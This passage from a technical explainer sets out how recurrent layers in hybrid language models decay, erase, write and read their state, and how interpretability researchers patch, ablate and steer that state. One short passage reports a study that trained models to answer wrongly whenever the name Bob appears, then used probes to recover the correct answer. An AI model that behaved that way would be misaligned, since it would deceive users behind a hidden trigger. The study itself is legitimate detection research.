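# How language models erase, write and read their recurrent memory, and how researchers test it

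## The recurrent state and the four operations on it

A recurrent layer in a neural language model stores information about the text so far in a memory of fixed size, which it updates at every token (a word or piece of a word). Transformers, the dominant type of language model, instead use attention layers, which keep a separate record of every earlier token. Attention requires a lot of computing resources for long texts, so developers have begun to replace most, and sometimes all, of a model's attention layers with recurrent ones. This change matters for interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, because information about many earlier tokens is then stored together in a matrix that the model keeps rewriting.

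### Keys, values and queries

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the vector has 1,024 numbers, according to the model card. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Raising a token's logit makes the model more likely to produce that token next.

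Much of the computation in the stack operates on one position at a time. Attention layers and recurrent layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and both first compute three vectors from the residual stream. The key is an address, the value is the content to store under that address, and the query is the address to read from for the current token. A layer does this in several heads in parallel.

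An attention layer stores every key and value separately in a list, the key-value cache. It compares the current query with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely. The list grows with each token, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

Each head of a recurrent layer holds one matrix, the recurrent state S, instead of such a list. The head stores a key k and a value v by adding their outer product, kvᵀ, to S. The entry in row i and column j of the outer product is the i-th number of the key times the j-th number of the value. For example, the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 2) give a matrix with the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). With the key (0.6, 0.8), the same value spreads over both rows, as (0, 1.2) and (0, 1.6). To read, the head computes Sᵀq, the sum of the rows of S, each weighted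 by the corresponding number in the query q.

### Why a memory of fixed size needs editing

The simplest layer of this kind is linear attention, which only adds to its state. The state is the sum of the outer products of each token's key and value so far. A query returns the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the inner product of its key with the query. If the keys are at right angles to each other and have length one, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored there. If two keys overlap, reading one value also returns part of the other. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical article from the developers of software for running language models, gives an example with two keys at an angle of 60 degrees, where half of the unwanted value ends up in the output.

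A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so keys must overlap once a text is longer than d tokens, as *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) points out. A recurrent head in Qwen3.5-0.8B has 128 key dimensions, and the model accepts up to 262,144 tokens, or 2,048 for each available direction.

Addition also fails when facts change. SGLang gives the example of a text that first says a man is in Beijing and later says he has moved to Shanghai. If both passages produce the same key, linear attention stores the sum of the two values and returns a blend of the cities. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that old contents never leave such a state but only become a smaller share of a growing total, so the outputs for a given key mix old and new values.

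In exchange, developers get a memory that stays the same size however long the text is. In Qwen3-Next, an earlier model from the same team, each recurrent layer holds 32 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA*, put this at 2 megabytes per layer at 32-bit precision. For Kimi K3, a much larger model, SGLang reports about 54 megabytes of recurrent state per text on each processor, compared with about 27 kilobytes per token for the key-value caches of the remaining attention layers. At those sizes, the caches outgrow the recurrent state after about 2,000 tokens and reach about 27 gigabytes at a million tokens.

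### Decay, erase, write and read

Later layers therefore remove things from the state as well as adding them. The reference case is Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Yang and colleagues introduced and that the Qwen models use. With keys on the rows of the state and values on its columns, its update and its output are

Sₜ = a(I − b k kᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + b k vᵀ

o = Sₜᵀq

Here Sₜ₋₁ is the state before the token, I is the identity matrix, and k, v and q are the token's key, value and query. The decay gate a and the write strength b are numbers between 0 and 1 that each head computes for every token. The state has keys on its rows and values on its columns. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) uses the same layout. Yang and colleagues put the values on the rows, so their formulas are the transpose of these and multiply the state from the other side.

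The formula contains four operations:

- Decay multiplies the whole state by a. Everything in it shrinks by the same proportion, whatever its key.
- Erase multiplies the decayed state by (I − b k kᵀ). For a key of length one, this removes the fraction b of what the state holds along the direction k and leaves everything at right angles to k alone.
- Write adds b k vᵀ.
- Read multiplies the transposed state by the query. The state itself does not change.

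To illustrate each operation, suppose the state has rows (4, 0) and (0, 3), and a token arrives with k = (1, 0), v = (0, 2), a = 0.9 and b = 0.5.

| Step | First row of the state | Second row of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Before the token | (4, 0) | (0, 3) |
| After decay | (3.6, 0) | (0, 2.7) |
| After erase | (1.8, 0) | (0, 2.7) |
| After write | (1.8, 1) | (0, 2.7) |

The query (1, 0) now reads (1.8, 1), the sum of what remains of the old value and half of the new one. The token's key does not affect the second row, which has lost a tenth of its content through decay alone. Plain linear attention, which has no decay or erase and writes at full strength, would hold the rows (4, 2) and (0, 3), and the same query would read (4, 2).

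Keys in a trained model do not line up with the rows so neatly. An erase still removes exactly the intended fraction of the value at its own key, but it also changes the values at every key that overlaps with it. If the token's key were (0.6, 0.8), the decayed state would hold the value (2.16, 2.16) at that key. Removing half of that value would leave the rows at about (2.95, −0.65) and (−0.86, 1.84). A query of (1, 0) would then return a negative second component that no token stored.

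### Erase and write as one correction

Although erase and write are separate terms in the formula, they can be merged into one. Let r be the value that the decayed state returns for the current key, r = (a Sₜ₋₁)ᵀk. The update then becomes

Sₜ = a Sₜ₋₁ + b k (v − r)ᵀ

In the example, r is (3.6, 0), the difference v − r is (−3.6, 2), and half of that is (−1.8, 1). Adding this to the first row of the decayed state gives (1.8, 1), as before. The layer reads the value stored at the key and moves it part of the way towards the new value. For a key of length one, reading at that key afterwards returns (1 − b)r + b v. If b = 1, the new value completely replaces the old one, and if b = 0, the state only decays.

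This is the delta rule, an error-correcting update from 1960. DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, introduced it to matrix memories of this kind. The update is equivalent to one step of gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, on the squared error ½‖Sᵀk − v‖², with b as the step size. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, call v − r the residual, the part of the value that the memory does not already predict. This residual is unrelated to the residual stream. If a text repeats something that the state already holds at full strength, v − r is close to zero and the token barely changes the state, even if its write term b k vᵀ is large. Measuring writing by the size of that term alone therefore overestimates the change, because the erase cancels much of it.

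The result also depends on whether the model looks up the old value before or after the decay. Gupta and colleagues give a version of the recurrence that looks it up before the decay. In the example, r would then be (4, 0), and the first row would end at (1.6, 1) instead of (1.8, 1). The difference shrinks as a approaches 1, but a researcher reporting how much a model erased has to know which version its code runs.

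Each later decay shrinks what a write stored, and each later erase removes part of it if the new key overlaps with the write's own key. Without overlap, only the decay matters, and it compounds. At a = 0.99, about 37 per cent of a write is left after 100 tokens, and at a = 0.9, about 35 per cent is left after ten.

Gated DeltaNet also applies a further gate to the vector o, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains, and then combines the heads with a learned projection before adding the result to the residual stream. A large reading inside a head can therefore contribute little to the model's prediction.

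### How the update rules differ

Peng and colleagues call decay a blunt tool because it cannot remove only the values stored at specific keys. The delta rule can, but it edits one key at a time and cannot quickly clear the state when the topic changes. Yang and colleagues therefore combined the two in Gated DeltaNet and tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on finding one item in a long text. With a pass-key in 8,000 tokens of text, DeltaNet, which uses only the delta rule, scored 98.8 per cent and Mamba-2, which uses only decay, scored 30.4 per cent. With a number in 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 18.6 per cent and Mamba-2 scored 56.2. Gated DeltaNet scored above 91 per cent in both cases, but dropped to 29.6 per cent on the number task at 8,000 tokens. The scores fit this account of each operation's strengths, but they compare whole models and do not isolate either operation within a model.

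The table lists six rules in the same orientation. Diag(w) is a diagonal matrix that gives each key channel (each row of the state) its own decay factor.

| Layer | State update | Decay | Erase | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Sₜ₋₁ + k vᵀ | none | none | full strength |
| Mamba-2 | a Sₜ₋₁ + k vᵀ | whole state | none | full strength |
| DeltaNet | (I − b k kᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + b k vᵀ | none | at the write key | strength b |
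| Gated DeltaNet | a(I − b k kᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + b k vᵀ | whole state | at the write key | strength b |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − b k kᵀ)Diag(w)Sₜ₋₁ + b k vᵀ | per channel | at the write key | strength b |
| RWKV-7 | (Diag(w) − (c⊙κ)κᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + k vᵀ | per channel | at a separate key κ | no separate gate |

All six read with a query in essentially the same way. Mamba-2 comes from a different line of research, on state-space models, but its update fits into the same table because these models are closely related mathematically to variants of attention, as *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) showed.

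*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Kimi Delta Attention as an extension of Gated DeltaNet with finer gating. It can let one channel fade within a few tokens while another persists. Kimi Delta Attention still uses a single number b for both erasing and writing, whereas Hatamizadeh and colleagues give each operation its own gate.

RWKV-7 departs further from the pattern, because its erase and write can no longer be read as one correction at one key. Its removal key κ and the key it writes to come from the same vector, but the model rescales that vector's channels differently for each, so it can erase in one direction and write in another. The vector c in the table sets how much it erases in each channel, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. *SANE* (2026), a paper on the stability of such models in extremely long texts, condenses the rule into two parts, a matrix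 that transforms the old state and a single outer product that adds to it.

The models also differ in how quickly decay can erase their state. Yang and colleagues let a approach zero, which erases almost all of a Gated DeltaNet state in a single token. Peng and colleagues keep the decay factors of RWKV-7 above roughly 0.55 because training is more stable that way, so decay alone can remove at most about 45 per cent of a channel per token. In Kimi K3, according to SGLang, the lower limit is about 0.007, so decay can remove up to about 99 per cent.

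### Recurrent and attention layers in one model

RWKV-7 uses only recurrent layers, but the large models in current use are mostly hybrids. They usually repeat a group of three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers in six such groups, and each layer is followed by a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Its 18 recurrent layers have 16 heads each, which makes 288 state matrices of 128 by 128, or about 4.7 million numbers that store information from earlier positions. Qwen lists the same arrangement for the 4-billion-parameter version, which has eight groups, and the 397-billion-parameter version, which has 15.

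Other developers vary the type of recurrent layer and its ratio to attention layers. In an overview of hybrid architectures, Raschka counts 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 attention layers in Qwen3-Next, and 20 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 7 attention layers in Kimi Linear. Ling 2.5 has seven recurrent layers for every attention layer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, and Nemotron 3 Super has 40 Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 attention layers.

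Developers keep some attention layers because they give the model direct access to individual earlier tokens, which a compressed state cannot guarantee. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear needs up to 75 per cent less key-value cache than a model with attention in every layer, as expected if about three in four of its layers keep no cache.

It is harder to establish whether hybrids are also better at predicting text. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear outperformed full attention under an identical training recipe, but they developed Kimi Linear. Cerruti and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters and found that adding attention layers to a recurrent stack generally improved its predictions but slowed its training. Raschka warns against crediting the layout for differences between released models, since they also differ in training data, numerical precision and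 much else. The layout also makes recurrent memory harder to study, because information from an early token can reach a late one through the states or through the caches, and a change in the output does not by itself show which route it took.

### Terms for experiments on trained models

An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to an internal quantity while the model runs, to find out what depends on it. In activation patching, the researcher records a quantity while the model runs on one text and inserts the recorded value during a run on another text. For example, a researcher might record a state while the model processes a sentence about Paris and insert it while the model processes a sentence about Rome. If this makes the model answer "Paris" in the Rome run, the state carried at least enough of the information to change the answer.

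In an ablation, a researcher removes a component or a contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or by skipping one token's write. The erase in the update formula is different because it is part of the model's normal operation and happens at every token with b above zero. A researcher can also ablate the erase itself by deleting the term b k kᵀ, and the state then keeps what the model would have removed.

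A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild an internal quantity from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that these entries, called atoms, correspond to recognisable things such as names or list numbers, which single numbers in a vector or matrix rarely do. Most sparse autoencoders work on vectors from the residual stream. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained one on the states of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which the paper calls a cache, and made each atom an outer product to match the shape of the model's writes. Describing such an atom takes 256 numbers, while an unrestricted matrix of the same size takes 16,384.

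Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far an intervention shifts the model's prediction. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token, it is the sum over all tokens x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If P gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Exchanging P and Q gives about 0.37, so a reported value means little unless the author states which distribution comes first. Young puts the distribution after the intervention first and the unmodified model's second.

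## Intervening on a recurrent state and on a residual stream

Researchers developed patching and ablation mainly on transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that this work leaves open questions about recurrent models, such as how a state stores and updates information and how to trace causal effects across state updates. Within a single layer, researchers can calculate exactly how an edit affects later states, because the update rule is linear in the state.

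### What each kind of edit changes

A residual vector belongs to one token and one layer. If a researcher replaces the vector at token 40 after layer 9, the vectors at the first 39 tokens stay the same. The change affects the later layers at token 40, and the attention and recurrent layers among them pass it on to later tokens. Token 41 still enters the model with its own unedited vector.

Attention layers allow more selective edits. A researcher can delete the key-value cache entry for token 12 and leave all other entries unchanged. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, describe a narrower edit, in which setting one attention score to minus infinity prevents token 40 from using token 12 in one head, while token 41 can still use it. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026), a study of prompts whose parts conflict, replaces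 attention weights and value vectors independently to separate how much a token contributes from what it contributes.

A recurrent state is the sum of what remains of all earlier writes, so no row, column or cell belongs to a particular token. To remove token 12 alone, a researcher has to know what that token wrote and how every later decay and erase has changed it. The researcher also has no separate attention weight to edit, because how strongly token 40 reads the value from token 12 depends on the key, the write strength, the query and all the updates in between. Any edit to the state carries over to the next token, which starts from the edited matrix.

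### How an edit travels to later tokens

Suppose a researcher adds a matrix E to the state of one Gated DeltaNet head, just after the head has processed a token. Let S be the state in the unedited run, S′ the state in the edited run and D = S′ − S the difference between them. At first, D equals E. At the next token, both runs apply the same update:

S′ₜ = aₜ(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ)S′ₜ₋₁ + bₜkₜvₜᵀ

Sₜ = aₜ(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + bₜkₜvₜᵀ

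Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the write and leaves

Dₜ = aₜ(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ)Dₜ₋₁

Each later token therefore multiplies the edit by one more matrix of this form. A query q reads an extra Dᵀq. The formula does not include the old contents of the state, so this extra amount is the same whatever else the head has stored, and doubling E doubles it. Young derives the same recursion, but the paper's formulas place the keys on the rows of the state in the update and on its columns in the read.

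If a = 0.95 at every token and no later key overlaps the edit's key, about 36 per cent of the edit (0.95²⁰) remains after 20 tokens. If one of those tokens writes to exactly the same key as the edit with b = 0.5, about 18 per cent remains.

Partial overlap also changes the key direction of the edit. Suppose E stores a value w under the key (1, 0), and the next token has the key (0.6, 0.8), with a = 0.95 and b = 0.5. The edit is then stored under (0.78, −0.23). Reading with the query (1, 0) returns 0.78w, compared with 0.95w without overlap. Reading with the query (0, 1), which would have returned none of w before, now returns −0.23w. The value w keeps its direction because decay and erase act only on the key side.

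How much the erase matters depends on the keys and the decay. For random directions in 128 dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/128, so an erase with b = 0.5 would remove about 0.4 per cent of the value at the edit's key per token, much less than the 5 per cent removed by a decay of 0.95. Trained keys are not random, and if a is very close to 1, even a small overlap can make the erase remove more than the decay does. Young omits the erase when predicting how an edit changes the logits, because the learned atoms overlap little with most later keys, and uses a fitted factor to account for the remainder.

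Other update rules preserve edits for longer. In plain linear attention, an edit stays at full strength indefinitely. The analysis in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) implies that the same is true in DeltaNet, which has no decay, as long as no later key overlaps with the edit.

The derivation assumes that the layer's keys, values and gates are the same in both runs. They depend on the layer's input, which comes from the text and the layers below. If the text is fixed, an edit to a state in layer 9 cannot change that layer's input, so the formula is exact for layer 9. The layers above receive different inputs and compute different keys and gates, so the formula does not describe their states.

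It also fails in layer 9 itself if the researcher edits the residual stream below it, or edits the states of several layers at once. Writing A for a(I − b k kᵀ), W for the write, and A′ and W′ for the same quantities in the edited run, the difference becomes

Dₜ = A′ₜDₜ₋₁ + (A′ₜ − Aₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + (W′ₜ − Wₜ)

The second term depends on everything the state already held, and the third adds a new difference at every token whose write has changed. Generating text freely also adds differences, because the inputs to all layers differ once the edited run picks a different token.

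An edited state can influence the output through the current token's read or through the states that later tokens read. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), a study of Mamba models, separates these routes with derivatives, which measure how the final residual vectors respond to a small change in a state. One average derivative includes both routes, and another leaves out the route through later states of the same layer. The study uses the state after the current token has updated it. Using the state before the update gave the same qualitative result except on a task about typos, where the current token writes the correction into the state. A researcher who patches "the state at token 40" therefore has to specify whether token 40 has already updated it.

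### Where to intervene

A recurrent layer offers several places for an intervention, and they answer different questions.

| Site | What the edit changes | What an effect can show |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | The token's key, value, query and gates, and the input to every later layer | Information at this token and depth matters, by whatever route |
| Key | Where the token writes and what it erases | The address matters |
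| Value | The content of the write | The stored content matters |
| Decay a | How much of all older content remains | The output depends on older content |
| Write strength b | Erase and write together | The token's update matters, but not which part of it |
| One write, b k vᵀ | The added matrix only | The output depends on what this token stored |
| Whole state | Everything the head has kept from earlier tokens | The head holds enough information to change the output |
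| Query or read output | What the current token takes from the state | The current token uses what it reads |

Several of these edits add a particular E to the state. Deleting a write gives E = −b k vᵀ. Replacing the value v with v′ gives E = b k(v′ − v)ᵀ, and replacing the decay a with a′ gives E = (a′ − a)(I − b kkᵀ)Sₜ₋₁. The recursion above applies to all of these edits from the next token on. Edits to the query or the read output do not change the state, so later tokens in that layer read the same values as before.

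A short convolution in the layer complicates the interpretation of edits, because it mixes each token's key, value and query vectors with those of the tokens just before it. An edit before the convolution therefore also changes what the next few tokens write, whereas an edit after it changes only one token's vectors. The documentation for TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, lists the vectors at both points (*transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_delta_net module*).

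The other step, a normalisation after the read, divides each head's reading by its root-mean-square size. Doubling a whole state doubles the reading, but the normalisation then cancels almost all of the change. A researcher who scaled the whole state and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the head was unimportant.

The convolution also prevented Sen Sharma and colleagues from cutting single links between tokens in Mamba. They calculated how much of one token's reading came directly from an earlier token and subtracted that part, but the model could often still use the earlier token when copying text or recalling facts. Mamba-2.8b's convolution covers four tokens, so the three tokens after the earlier one also contained information about it. A nonlinear function after the convolution made this leakage hard to calculate and subtract accurately.

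### Controls

Almost any large change to a state will shift the model's output, so a researcher needs to compare an edit with other edits that lack the property of interest. The simplest comparison is deletion, which removes a write without replacing it. Deletion measures how much the output depends on that write and provides a baseline for judging replacements. To test an atom, Young removed one of the model's writes and inserted the atom in its place. The atom succeeds at a position if it keeps the output closer to the original than deletion does.

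Researchers can use a random direction to measure how much of an intervention's effect comes from disturbing the model at all. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) applies this control to ordinary patching of hidden vectors, rotating the patched vector away from its original direction in steps while keeping its length fixed. The success rate fell steadily and reached 20.7 per cent when the direction was completely random. The paper attributes about a fifth of the effect to general disturbance and the rest to the vector's content.

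Such a comparison requires edits of equal size. For matrices, researchers usually match the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. But replacing a write with a random matrix of equal norm is a larger edit than deleting the write, because it removes the original and also adds an unrelated matrix. Two unrelated matrices of this size are nearly at right angles, so the change is about 1.4 times as large as deletion. If a random replacement does more damage than deletion, part of the difference may come from size alone.

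Changing the size of an edit can reverse a result. At its natural strength, F87, one of Young's atoms, beat deletion at about 93 per cent of positions. When Young scaled it up to the norm of the model's own write, the KL divergence rose to about 13 times that of deletion. Some measures also fail to separate good edits from random ones. A selectivity score in the same paper was above 0.99 for any rank-one matrix (a single outer product) of matched size, learned or random, so Young based the main comparison on KL divergence.

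Edits at other positions test whether an effect depends on context. At 150 positions where another atom was active, Young deleted the model's write, and the log-probability of the token linked to that atom fell by a median of 0.116. At 150 positions where that atom was inactive, adding it at up to four times its usual strength had no significant effect. This suggests that context matters, but the difference could also come from deleting a write in one case and adding an atom in the other. Making the same edit at both sets of positions would be a better test.

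As another control, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* shuffles the state's coordinates in a fixed order before reading it. The shuffled state contains the same numbers, so any advantage of the real state must come from their arrangement.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that even a well-controlled intervention shows only how a particular edit affects a chosen measure over the tested prompts. It does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism behind a behaviour, or that the result will hold on other prompts. Decoding information from a state is weaker evidence, because it shows a correlation but not whether the model uses that information. For example, a hybrid model's state might contain a name that the model instead retrieves from a key-value cache.

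### Obstacles in the software

The software that runs these models rarely keeps the states a researcher wants to edit. The 288 state matrices of Qwen3.5-0.8B take up about 19 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Saving them after every token of a 1,000-token text would take about 19 gigabytes.

Developers avoid this with fused kernels, programs for graphics processors that carry out several steps without saving the intermediate results. Modular's *gated_delta* documents one such kernel for Qwen3.5, which carries out the whole update and the read together and looks up the old value after the decay. Each processing thread keeps one column of the state in the chip's fastest memory while it works through the text. The kernel returns the readings for all tokens but overwrites the stored state, so the intermediate states are lost. To obtain them, a researcher has to stop after each token of interest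 or recompute the recurrence in slower code.

Overwriting also makes it easy to contaminate an experiment. If a researcher tests an atom, a deletion and a random write in turn from the same stored state, each run changes the starting point of the next. Young copies the state before each run, which takes about 1.4 times as long, and warns that skipping this step biases the results towards whichever condition runs last.

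According to Modular, the stored state typically uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. If a researcher edits the stored copy, rounding can undo a change of less than about 0.4 per cent to an entry.

Continuing a run from a stored state can itself introduce errors. A code change shown on the code-viewing website SemanticDiff fixes a bug in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next that affected runs of several tokens starting from a stored state, which many state-editing experiments use. Researchers can check for such errors by stopping a run, continuing it from an unedited copy of the state and comparing the output with that of an uninterrupted run. The two outputs should match apart from small rounding differences.

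Interpretability tools only partly support these layers. While a model processes a prompt, TransformerLens gives access to the query, key, value, write strength, decay and read output of a Gated DeltaNet layer, but its documentation lists no access point for the state itself. During generation, it gives access only to the layer's input and output, so it cannot directly support an experiment that edits a write partway through an answer.

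TransformerLens can also compute an "effective attention" matrix, which estimates how much each earlier token contributes to a later reading. It multiplies the match between query and key by the write strength and all the decays in between, but leaves out the erase. Suppose one token stores a value and the next writes to the same key with b = 1. The second token removes the first value completely, yet the matrix still gives the first token a weight, reduced only by decay. According to the documentation, the calculation also uses keys and queries before the layer has scaled them to length one. Researchers can use the matrix to find candidates for an intervention, but not to tell whether the model has erased something.

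### Transformer methods on recurrent models in 2024

Two 2024 studies tested how well existing methods worked on recurrent models. Both used Mamba, which, like its successor Mamba-2, has no erase operation.

Sen Sharma and colleagues investigated where Mamba-2.8b recalls facts and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. In a typical example, the model first processes "Michael Jordan professionally played" and predicts basketball. A second run replaces the name with Pelé, and the prediction changes to soccer. The researchers then repeated the Pelé run with one internal vector, or the same kind of vector in a window of ten layers, taken from the Jordan run. They measured how much of the probability of "basketball" this restored:

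indirect effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

If the probabilities were 0.8 in the Jordan run, 0.05 in the Pelé run and 0.5 after patching, the indirect effect would be 0.6.

The "states" that the paper patches are residual vectors and, inside each layer, the gate, the layer's output and the output of the recurrent computation. None of them is the recurrent state. The output of the recurrent computation is the closest to the read output described above. Patching it shows that a token uses what it reads, but not how the memory stores the fact.

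Across 400 facts, patching residual vectors had strong effects at the last token of the subject in early to middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Patching the output of the recurrent computation had strong effects only at the end of the prompt, much like patching attention outputs in transformers. In Pythia, patching the feed-forward outputs had strong effects at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. The researchers found no component in Mamba with that pattern.

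The researchers came closest to testing the memory when they tried to block information from flowing out of a token. They could not cut individual links between tokens, so they replaced the vector that enters a token's convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens, again in windows of ten layers. In a test on 700 facts, blocking the tokens outside the subject, which specify the relation, lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50 per cent in early to middle layers. Blocking the subject's tokens had the strongest effects in the early layers and in layers 43 to 48.

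This supports the view that Mamba carries information about the relation and the subject forward at different depths. But the edit also changes the decay and the read, which Mamba computes from the same vector as the write, and the average vector still writes something to the state. The edit also affects all later tokens, so Sen Sharma and colleagues make no strong claim about the last token's role.

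The study also changed individual facts by editing the model's weights with ROME, a method developed for transformers. On 2,000 examples, edits worked across a range of early to middle layers, and best in the matrix that produces the layer's output. These edits affect every text the model processes afterwards, while a state edit affects only the current text. A linear approximation of each model's computation retrieved more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba, compared with 11 in Pythia.

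In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested a broader set of methods on Mamba and versions of RWKV. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's final decoding step to a residual vector from an earlier layer to get a provisional prediction. Another, the tuned lens, first passes the vector through a trained linear map with an offset. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

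They also trained models to answer incorrectly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, and tested whether simple classifiers could still find the correct answer in the residual stream. They trained the classifiers on easy questions without Bob and tested them on hard questions with him. A logistic regression scored 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for a comparable transformer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like the lenses, these classifiers work on recurrent models because such models also have a residual stream, and they provide no direct evidence about the state.

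For steering, Paulo and colleagues edited the recurrent state as well as the residual stream. They first used an existing method that averages the difference between residual vectors from examples with and without a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and adds the result to the residual stream. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the comparable transformer, and had little effect on some behaviours. Adding the same kind of average difference between recurrent states to the state also steered both Mamba and RWKV-5. Combining the two methods had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but less than the sum of their effects. The researchers suggest that residual steering already changes the state, which is consistent with the general formula for D when an edit alters a layer's inputs.

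In another demonstration, the researchers asked RWKV-5 for a story about dogs. At the last token before the answer, they made one edit, adding the difference between the model's states for "Use French" and "Write in English". The model wrote in French. A single edit can therefore affect a whole passage, whereas residual steering normally adds its vector at every generated token. The paper gives only individual examples, and they do not show how long the edit lasted in the state, because a few French words in the answer make further French more likely even if the edit has faded.

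## Erasing: how the model removes what it has stored

People use "erasing" for decay, for removing what a state holds at a particular key, and for a researcher's ablation of a stored write, and each leaves a different state.

### Decay, erase and ablation

Suppose a state has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 3). The key (1, 0) returns the value (4, 0), and the key (0, 1) returns the value (0, 3). The table shows what remains after each kind of removal.

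| Removal | Cause | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay with a = 0.9 | The model, at every token | (3.6, 0) | (0, 2.7) |
| Full erase at the key (0.6, 0.8) | The model, at a token with this key and b = 1 | (2.56, −1.44) | (−1.92, 1.08) |
| Ablation of the write that stored (4, 0) | A researcher | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |

The ablation removes one value and leaves the other intact because the researcher subtracts the exact matrix that one token added. The model's erase step instead acts on whatever the state returns for the current key, whichever tokens put it there, so it cannot target an individual write.

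Models such as Mamba-2 have decay but no erase, so recent information outweighs older information only because it has had less time to fade. Suppose a text gives a man's location and corrects it 50 tokens later, and the model writes both values under the same key, with a = 0.99 throughout. Just after the correction, reading that key returns the new value plus about 61 per cent of the old one. Both then fade at the same rate, so the old value stays at about 61 per cent of the new one however long the text continues. A full erase at the correction would have removed the old value.

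Erasing can also keep a state from growing without limit, even in a model with no decay. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) derives a long-run bound for DeltaNet:

E‖S‖² ≤ 2 E‖v‖² / λ

Here ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the state, E stands for an average, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of kkᵀ. λ measures how much the keys cover the direction they cover least. If the keys never point in some direction, λ is zero and the bound sets no limit, because erasing never removes what is stored in that direction. If keys of length one spread evenly over 128 dimensions, λ is 1/128, and the typical size of the state is at most 16 times that of a value vector, however long the text is. A researcher who sees a state level off in a long text therefore cannot conclude that decay is responsible.

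### Damage to overlapping keys

The erase in the table damaged both stored values, although neither of them had the key (0.6, 0.8). That key overlaps with both of theirs, so the layer first reads a mixture of the two values:

r = 0.6 × (4, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 3) = (2.4, 2.4)

It then subtracts 0.6r from the first row and 0.8r from the second. The key (1, 0) now returns (2.56, −1.44), which is 64 per cent of its original value minus some of the other key's value. The key (0, 1) returns 36 per cent of its original value minus a larger amount of the other's.

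Erasing at key k with strength b changes what another key j returns by −b(k·j)r, where k·j is the inner product of the two keys and r is the old value at k. The same token's write of the new value v adds b(k·j)v. The total change is b(k·j)(v − r), so the damage to what j returns is greatest when the new value is very different from the old one, as when the text corrects an earlier fact.

If keys pointed in random directions, a single erase would disturb an unrelated value only slightly, but a long text involves thousands of erases. Several research groups have tried to give the model more control over what an erase removes.

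### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In Gated DeltaNet-2, Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, replaced the shared strength b with two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The erase gate m has one number for each key channel, and the write gate n has one for each value channel. At each token, the layer does the following:

1. It applies decay to each row of the state, giving S̄ = Diag(w)Sₜ₋₁.
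2. It multiplies the key by the erase gate, giving the erase vector e = m⊙k.
3. It reads the old content with this vector, r = S̄ᵀe.
4. It multiplies the value by the write gate, giving z = n⊙v.
5. It updates the state to Sₜ = S̄ + k(z − r)ᵀ.

If every entry of m and n equals the same number b, the layer becomes Kimi Delta Attention (KDA).

To see what the erase gate changes, take the same state and key as before, without decay, and let m be (1, 0). The erase vector is then (0.6, 0), so the layer reads (2.4, 0), which comes from the first row alone. After the subtraction, the rows are (2.56, 0) and (−1.92, 3). The second row keeps its 3 but picks up −1.92 from the first, because the erase gate only selects what the layer reads, and the layer still subtracts along the whole key.

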